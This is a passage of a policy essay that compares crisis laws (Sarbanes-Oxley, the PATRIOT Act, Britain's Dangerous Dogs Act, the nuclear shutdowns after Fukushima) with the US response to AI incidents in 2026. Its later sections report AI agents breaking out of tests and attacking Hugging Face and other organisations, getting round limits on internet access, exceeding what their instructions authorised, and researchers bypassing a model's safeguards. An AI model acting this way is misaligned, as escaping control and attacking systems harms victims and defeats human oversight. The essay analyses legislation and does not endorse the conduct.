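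Coffee took this theory from the economist Mancur Olson, and it closely resembles Culpepper's account of quiet politics. According to the theory, once the public loses interest, the lobbies recover their influence and get legislators and regulators to weaken the law. In a letter published in Leiter Reports' *Coffee v. Bainbridge, Ribstein, & Romano*, Coffee wrote that lobbyists were gradually cutting back both Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He therefore saw no need for the sunset rule that he took Romano to be proposing, under which a crisis law would lapse unless Congress renewed it. In her 2005 article, Romano had proposed only a compulsory periodic review of emergency laws.

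If Coffee is right, waiting for calm would produce a weaker law or none, rather than a more careful version of the same law. California's move from SB 1047 to the weaker SB 53 is consistent with this.

The history of the consulting ban fits both sides of the dispute. Levitt failed to get a full ban in 2000, when few voters were interested, and succeeded in 2002, when many were angry. Coffee's theory explains this well, because the accounting firms had powerful friends in Congress until the scandals discredited them. But an expert panel that Levitt had requested had also reviewed 126 audits, 37 of them by firms that did other work for the company besides tax advice. The panel found no case in which that work had harmed the audit, and thought it had helped in about a quarter of the 37. Congress may have resisted Levitt in 2000 because of lobbying, because his case was weak, or both.

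Congress took much longer over the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Bainbridge still condemned several of its corporate governance rules as further quackery, and Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, blamed its political origins for the high cost of implementing it. If they are right, haste cannot be the whole problem, and more time for hearings would not be enough to solve it.

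### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and achieved

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and could not say whether its benefits exceeded its costs. They found that the direct costs were substantial, especially for small companies, and came mostly from section 404. One estimate put the average first-year cost for America's thousand largest companies at $5.9 million each. In an early survey cited by Romano, small companies expected to spend about 0.9% of their revenue on outside help with section 404, and large ones about 0.06%. Only ten small companies replied, but later research confirmed that the costs were higher for small companies relative to their size.

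The duty was costly, and it took effect before anyone had a reliable estimate of its full cost. The SEC had estimated an average cost of $91,000 for the work that companies did themselves, and had said that it could not estimate what auditors would charge. Critics often go further and say that the government had no idea what it was imposing. Bainbridge cites a calculation that larger companies spent eighty times the SEC's estimate in the first year. Coates and Srinivasan object that this comparison is unfair because the estimate excluded auditors' charges.

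The costs fell as companies and auditors gained experience and the rules became looser. The new oversight board simplified the audits in 2007, which reduced costs by about a quarter. Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the auditor's check in 2010, and in 2012 it gave most newly listed companies up to five years to comply. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of about $350,000 for the check.

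These changes were probably partly repairs to a faulty law and partly the weakening that Coffee predicted, since small companies had lobbied hard but also had a real grievance. Coates and Srinivasan add that Congress had planned for such changes by letting the board relax its own requirements. Other parts of the act were harder to correct. Before 2002, stock exchanges and the SEC had their own rules on audit committees and consulting, which they could revise. Once Congress had put the rules into a statute, only Congress could remove them.

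The benefits are harder to measure. Company accounts seem to have become more reliable after 2002, and auditors' share of the frauds detected at public companies rose from 6% to 24%. But the scandals themselves probably made auditors more careful, since Arthur Andersen had just collapsed. In a government survey from 2013, 80% of companies thought the auditor's check had improved their controls, and 46% thought it helped them prevent and detect fraud. In an earlier survey by the SEC, only 19% thought section 404 had brought them a net benefit, and another 20% thought its costs and benefits were about equal. Companies pay these costs while much of the benefit goes to investors, so their answers don't show whether the total benefits exceed the costs.

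Some of the most pessimistic predictions about the act were wrong or remain unproven. Critics blamed it for a fall in the number of small companies listing on American stock exchanges, but most of that fall occurred in 2001, before the act passed. They also predicted many more lawsuits. Securities lawsuits increased between 2002 and 2004 but soon returned to their earlier level.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

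President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The House approved the final text by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. A House committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but House leaders replaced it overnight with one closer to the Senate's, and many members voted on the replacement without having read it.

Part of the act addressed a real cause of the attacks. The official commission on 11 September later found that intelligence officers and criminal investigators had failed to share what they knew about some of the hijackers, partly because they misunderstood the legal limits on doing so. The act removed some of those limits. Other parts had little to do with the attacks. One gave police across the country clear authority to search a property and tell the owner afterwards, a power that the Justice Department had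 wanted for ordinary crime. In 2013, only 51 of 11,129 requests to use this power concerned terrorism.

Congress also had to amend the act. Its best-known provision, section 215, let the government demand business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. In 2014 a government oversight board reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it the next month.

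This programme, the most widely criticised use of the act, depended partly on wording that Congress chose more than four years after the rush to legislate in 2001. Sixteen provisions of the act were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After months of debate, Congress renewed section 215 with some changes in March 2006, before the programme started using it. The section now covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government relied on that word to justify collecting nearly everyone's records.

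Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the act's overall costs and benefits. The costs include a loss of privacy, which has no agreed monetary value, and the benefits depend on what attacks might have happened without the act.

### Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old girl, in Bradford. The press covered this and several other attacks heavily that spring. The home secretary, Kenneth Baker, introduced a bill that passed all its House of Commons stages in a single sitting on 10 June. It became law on 25 July, about ten weeks after the attack on Khan. Animal charities had campaigned for years for a national register of dogs, but the government rejected the idea.

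The Dangerous Dogs Act banned people from breeding or selling four types of dog: the pit bull terrier, the Japanese tosa, the dogo Argentino and the fila Brasileiro. Owners could keep dogs they already had if they met strict conditions. The act also made it a crime to let any dog get dangerously out of control in a public place. This rule was broader and more useful, because a dog of any type can bite someone.

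The ban addressed the attacks in the news more than dog bites in general. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, counted 30 people killed by dogs between 1991 and 2016, 21 of them by dogs that were not of a banned type. It used these figures to argue against bans by breed. But the other nine deaths involved types that made up a very small share of British dogs, which suggests that the banned types were unusually dangerous.

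The act soon caused practical problems. Pit bulls are not a breed recognised by Britain's Kennel Club, so owners and police argued in court about whether a dog counted as one. Judges had to order banned dogs destroyed when their owners had broken the rules, even if the dogs had never hurt anyone. Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997. In 2014 it extended the rule on out-of-control dogs to private property, where many serious attacks take place.

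There is little sign that the act reduced injuries. One study compared patients with bites at an emergency department before the act and two years later, and concluded that it had done little to protect the public. Researchers at the University of Liverpool found that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to about 15 in 2018. These figures make it hard to argue that the act succeeded, but they do not prove that it failed, because admissions might have risen even more without it.

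### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's other reactors stopped one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two later ran for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015, under stricter safety standards. No statute ordered the shutdown, so it was more a crisis decision than crisis legislation.

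Japan replaced most of the lost power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity became more expensive. Prices rose by as much as 38%, with the increase in each region depending largely on how much it had relied on nuclear power. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people used when it cost more, and how many more people died in cold weather because they cut back on heating.

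Researchers estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants in response to the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, which contain 28% of its population. They cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. Radiation has killed very few people so far, if any. They concluded that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident did.

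That comparison doesn't settle the third test. A shutdown's benefit is the harm it prevents from future accidents, which may be larger or smaller than the harm from the accident that has already happened. Japan has many earthquakes, and in 2011 nobody knew whether its other plants had the same weaknesses, so a short closure for inspections would have been easy to defend. The estimate is stronger evidence against keeping nearly all the reactors closed for years, or against letting poor households pay the higher prices without help.

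Germany went further, although its reactors faced no comparable tsunami risk. Within days of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest plants to close for three months. On 30 June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep them closed and to shut the remaining nine by the end of 2022.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the nuclear power. They then estimated the value of the extra fuel, carbon emissions and deaths from air pollution. In their 2019 working paper, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year and attributed over 70% of it to air pollution, which they estimated killed about 1,100 more people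 a year. In the 2022 journal version, they gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

Unlike the Japanese study, this one also considered the benefit of avoiding accidents. The researchers concluded that the phase-out would be worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated how likely or how expensive a nuclear accident was. The true cost was lower if the decision led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, but even their lowest estimate is a large annual sum.

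The German law also needed correcting. In 2016 the country's constitutional court ruled that the government owed power companies compensation for some of their losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

However, panic doesn't fully explain the phase-out, because Germany had passed a law in 2002, with no recent disaster, that would have closed its reactors at around the same time. Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010, then returned to roughly the earlier schedule after Fukushima. If the 2011 law was a mistake, so was the very similar 2002 law, which took years of negotiation with the power companies.

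### The results compared

The table applies the three tests to all five cases. The answers for Sarbanes-Oxley draw on Romano and on Coates and Srinivasan.

| Case | Did it address the cause? | Did it need repair? | Did benefits exceed costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Partly | Yes, mainly section 404 | Unknown |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Partly | Yes, mainly section 215 | Unknown |
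| Dangerous Dogs Act, 1991 | Partly, as most dogs that kill are not of a banned type | Yes, in 1997 and 2014 | Doubtful, with no clear fall in injuries |
| Japan's nuclear shutdown, 2011 to 2015 | Yes at first, less so as it went on | Yes, by gradual restarts | Doubtful, but the accidents avoided are unknown |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 | Hardly, as German plants face no such tsunamis | Yes, over compensation | Probably not |

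All five laws needed repair, but legislatures eventually amend most important laws. The first test, how well each law fitted its disaster, separates them better. The rules that fitted worst were old proposals, such as the searches in the PATRIOT Act, or responses to recent news, such as the ban on four types of dog. On the third test, the most common answer is that nobody knows or the evidence is weak.

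### Why these cases can't settle the question

People remember these cases because they are notorious. A crisis law that worked well and cost little attracts few critics and few studies. Researchers who looked among laws that nobody complains about would find more like the Oil Pollution Act. Britain's poll tax, a flat local tax on each adult, provoked riots in 1990 and was replaced three years later, even though no disaster prompted it and officials had studied it for a long time.

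A fair test would compare each crisis law with what the same legislature would have done in a calmer year, which nobody can observe. The legislature might have passed a better law. It might also have passed a weaker one, acted much later or done nothing, as Coffee's theory predicts. A careful law on irresponsible owners would have been better than the Dangerous Dogs Act, but in a calmer year Parliament might just as easily have passed no law at all.

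Some fields have hardly any laws passed in calm periods to compare with those passed after disasters. Romano and Bainbridge both cite the legal historian Stuart Banner, who found that most major new securities regulation in Britain and the United States over three centuries followed a crash. They treat this pattern as a reason to be suspicious of such regulation. But if nearly all securities laws follow crashes, the record can't show that those laws are worse than laws passed at other times.

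Nobody seems to have tested, across a large number of laws, whether legislatures have to amend the ones they passed quickly more often. Romano acknowledged in 2005 that nobody had systematically examined the pattern of financial laws passed in a crisis. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan came closer in 2008, when they studied why Congress amends some major laws sooner than others, but they focused on political conditions such as divided government and did not compare laws passed after disasters with the rest.

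Researchers could test this by taking several hundred statutes, recording how many days passed between a disaster and the vote, and counting later amendments, repeals and defeats in court. They would have to compare laws on similar subjects, since tax laws change every year whatever their quality. They would also need to separate the effect of haste from the effect of how much a law demands. Companies have more reason to lobby for amendments to a law that requires them to change what they do than to one that only makes them publish a document, and legislatures may be more willing to pass demanding laws after a disaster.

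## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. More disclosures followed over the summer. If the argument for early laws is right, public attention should then have jumped and Congress should have hastily passed a law. By 4 December Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI. Companies paused some of their work, President Trump obtained voluntary promises from them, and members of Congress promoted bills, several of which they had drafted before the incidents. The year's most abrupt government intervention came in June, a month before the first of these disclosures, without a vote in any legislature.

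### The June order against Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

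Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that lets agencies impose "interim controls" on emerging technology.

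The stated reason for the order was an unacceptable risk that someone would use the models for military intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* pointed out, but a cybersecurity finding had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws.

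The legal basis was doubtful for two reasons. The regulation concerns a limited group of countries, but the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of American allies. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers, not the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would probably not have needed that bill if the law already clearly covered remote access.

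The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, claimed the finding made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that less capable models, including a competitor's, could also find them. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, but a group of cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter.

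### Was it ad hoc regulation?

The two policy analysts quoted by R Street Institute warned that orders like this would make companies delay new models, because they could not know when or why the government would act. Members of Congress from both parties had related concerns. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly made major policy in private letters to single companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

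The complaint is largely justified. The government acted against one company, under no published standard, and gave a reason that did not match its actual concern. In its defence, an official who believes that a dangerous tool is in public use can't spend months writing a rule. The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

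The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government act quickly under a written procedure. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

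This procedure would have given Anthropic limited protection. Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so an 18-day order could begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The secretary would also have up to 30 days to decide after the company asked for a hearing. The company's main protection would have been the bill's high threshold, because a model that finds minor software flaws is far from causing a billion dollars of damage.

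The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited military intelligence in June, and a future secretary could do the same and argue that the limit did not apply.

The order had much of what critics dislike about crisis legislation, including haste, a narrow focus on one finding and a legal tool designed for something else. But it followed no disaster or public outcry. Officials wanted to stop a model and had no law written for that purpose. The executive branch improvises when it has no suitable law, which is an argument for early legislation that Anthropic did not make in 2024. Rozenshtein similarly concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off.

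Lutnick's order also put pressure on companies to take part in the government's voluntary programme. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

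### The incidents of July to September

Several incidents became public over the summer:

- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, as it later described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- **30 July.** Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
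- **Early September.** Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).
- **Late September.** OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face came closest to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI had no chance to prepare an explanation. Anthropic's breaches fit the definition less well, because the public learned of them about three months after the earliest one.

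All of these incidents were intrusions into computer systems, and they produced no images like those of oil-covered birds after the Exxon Valdez spill. Most people could learn what had happened only from the companies' reports or from the experts who examined them. The available polls can't show whether the incidents raised AI's salience.

### Why did the companies pause?

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a score. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

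OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access on the 20th. By the 25th the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On the 28th the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model. The model had not reliably kept to what its instructions authorised in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

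The companies' own findings explain these decisions better than public pressure does. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests on the model, which was not public, so nobody outside the company could have complained about the results. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, and national news covered them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later. If it had paused mainly to calm the public, it would probably have waited longer.

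However, outside pressure may have affected how much the companies found and disclosed. Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI a strong reason to investigate. By September the companies also faced a Senate inquiry, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and public warnings from their current and former employees. A company preparing to sell shares has a further reason to disclose serious problems, because investors can sue if it hides them. These pressures can exist even when voters care more about inflation than about AI.

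The pauses were also short, and the companies alone decided when the work was safe to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the large training run. Anthropic paused some work in August even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause, so a company can stop briefly without having promised to.

### The White House accord and the stalled Senate talks

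Trump opposed new restrictions on AI throughout the autumn. In September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson also indicated that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that ran past the election.

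On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a large developer that skipped its annual audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

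The accord came less than eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, a fairly quick response by the White House. But the accord may have made a law less likely, because opponents of legislation could point to commitments the companies had already made.

On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's negotiations had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, had been working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill before the election.

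These senators' bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, before the incidents. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed light rules and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. That dispute also predated the summer, and the incidents did not settle it.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, tried a narrower approach. In mid-September he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill without a formal vote, a request that any one senator can block by objecting. The bill would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them.

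### Bills from before and after the incidents

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to being a bill drafted before the incidents. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, but they based it on a much longer draft they had published on 4 June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office shows that the June draft already contained the central terms, including "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". The introduced text is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, so the sponsors had little time to respond to that news.

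Their bill still covered much of what went wrong. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. "Loss of control" of a model counts as such an incident, however little damage it does. If the 72 hours had begun with the finding of 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report. Large developers would also have to assess the risks of models they used only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

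The bill has gaps too. Its definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means, so if a model attacked a real organisation only because someone had set up the test wrongly, as in Anthropic's cases, the company could argue that the model had never escaped its control. The reporting section doesn't require anyone to warn the organisation under attack. Developers would report in confidence, and the Commerce Department would send an anonymised summary to Congress and the president once a year, starting by January 2028, but wouldn't have to publish it.

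The drafting was also untidy. The bill numbers its definitions but refers to them elsewhere by letter, which suggests that someone reorganised the text late. Such slips are easy to correct, but they are signs of haste in a bill that had months of preparation behind it.

In November Trahan was reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Her new version would widen incident reporting, which would directly address the gaps. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Such automated development was a prominent worry in 2026, but it did not cause the summer's breaches.

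The biggest change concerns state law. The introduced bill drops the June draft's three-year limit on overriding state laws but pre-empts state rules on fewer subjects. It was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of it from Rep. Trahan's office. Trahan's rework would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The incidents don't obviously explain this change, since pre-emption had always been unpopular with Democrats, who were about to control Congress.

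In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that the attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed "lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Government testers might notice that a model tends to break out, but the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three breaches happened during tests. More testing will create more opportunities for such breaches unless the testers can contain the models.

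Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Solender lists it among the existing proposals that drew renewed interest in September. It would have done little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know during the attack that its own agents were responsible. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

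Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already called for a ban in an open letter in October 2025. But one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring, is the ability to get into secured systems without permission, which closely matches the summer's events.

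A pause would have prevented the breaches by preventing the tests, but it would have stopped a great deal of harmless work too. The ban's definition of superintelligence is also awkward because one of its criteria is the ability to break into a secured system. Models had already done this by September, and few experts would call those models superintelligent. The ban would cover existing products if that ability alone were enough, but it might not cover the models that caused the breaches if a model had to meet every criterion.

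The table compares the four bills.

| Bill | First published | Main requirement | Would it have addressed the breaches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June 2026, bill in July | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Largely, but with no duty to warn victims |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Government tests of advanced AI | Partly, if the tests are secure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | By mid-September 2026 | Ability to shut systems down | Only if someone notices in time |
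| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Yes, by stopping most of the work |

Other proposals address the problem more directly. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want victims to be able to sue over hacking by AI agents. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of protection. These bills are also fairly narrow, and an incident involving biological weapons would need other rules.

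California legislators had proposed outside checks on AI well before the incidents. SB 813, introduced in February 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. AB 1405, introduced the same month, proposed a state register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations resemble the certifiers in SB 813.

Much of this fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The incidents gave legislators a new reason to promote ideas they already supported. How well each idea matched the breaches depended less on whether its drafters had rushed than on which risks had worried them. The June draft matched well because its drafters had expected models to escape control.

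### What the election changed

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new majorities take over in January 2027. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto with all members voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

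House Democrats can investigate without Republican help. Their committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The request isn't binding, but its deadline is shorter than the FRONTIER Act would require. From January the committees can also issue subpoenas, and Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, suggested on election night that his party would issue many.

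Democrats had not agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, had declined to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some future committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their powers. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Democrats also disagree about policy. Cantwell wants enforceable standards, audits before release and compulsory incident reports, while others prefer liability rules or federal charters like those for banks.

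The bills that moved fastest after the election had little to do with the breaches. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. After a scandal involving the head of Nvidia, members of both parties also tried to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill.

Within weeks, that scandal had won more support from congressional leaders for restrictions on chip exports than four months of AI incidents had won for any frontier safety bill. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a large Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. Several bills on chip exports were ready, and by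 the end of November both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding restrictions to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Neither the chip restrictions nor the bill on permits had become law by early December.

### What five months can show

The speed of the push on chips suggests that Trump's hostility and the filibuster don't fully explain why Congress failed to act on frontier safety. The chip bills faced the same president and needed the same 60 Senate votes. But they were aimed at a foreign rival, and their supporters had a clear story to tell about particular people and a defence bill to which they could attach the measures. Both parties already wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but they disagreed about whether frontier AI companies needed binding rules.

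Trump's opposition still makes 2026 a poor test of how legislatures respond to AI incidents in general. A president who wanted a law might have got one passed before the election, or pushed Congress into passing a bad one. The election gave candidates a reason to talk about AI, but it also took the House out of session for six weeks and gave Democrats a reason to wait for a larger majority.

Five months is also a short time for Congress to pass a law. It took longer than that to pass the 1938 drug law and the Oil Pollution Act after the disasters that prompted them, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stalled until a second large fraud became public. The summer's events could still lead to a federal AI law, especially if another incident follows.

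The events count against the strongest version of the argument, in which any publicly known incident sets off a rush to legislate. Someone who believes that version can reasonably reply that the breaches were too small, but the prediction is then hard to test unless they say in advance how much harm would be enough. A November article by lawyers in National Law Review seems to assume a higher threshold. It was published after all these disclosures and still said that comprehensive legislation might remain out of reach "absent a major AI incident".

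The incidents' effect on the quality of legislation is still unknown, because there is no new federal law to judge. If the new Congress passes a version of the FRONTIER Act, researchers could compare it clause by clause with the July 2026 text to see which duties legislators added because of the breaches, and whether those duties would help against any other kind of harm.

The act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up the reporting system and large developers at least a year to publish their safety plans. If Congress had passed the June draft with the same deadlines on the day it appeared, neither duty would have had to be in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face five weeks later. A law with these deadlines would have had to pass by the summer of 2025 to be fully in force by July 2026.

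## What is gained and lost by waiting for evidence?

A law passed in the summer of 2025 might have been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but its drafters would have had to guess that something like that could happen. Legislators who wait can learn from the attack, but only after it has harmed its victims. Whether waiting is worth it depends on how much legislators would learn, how likely serious harm is to come first, and how hard it would be to undo that harm or a mistaken law.

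### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict the social consequences of a technology early in its life. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time people discover the harmful consequences, he argued, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and controlling it is expensive, slow and extremely difficult.

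Part of the difficulty is political. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adapt to a technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct controls. AI already has such groups, including the super PACs that spent heavily on the 2026 midterms.

Governments can sometimes still control a model after its release. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of a government order because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can do the same for a model once its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are on thousands of other people's computers.

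Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched. The evidence dilemma also includes the risk that bad rules become entrenched, which gives legislators a reason to hesitate that is missing from his version of the dilemma.

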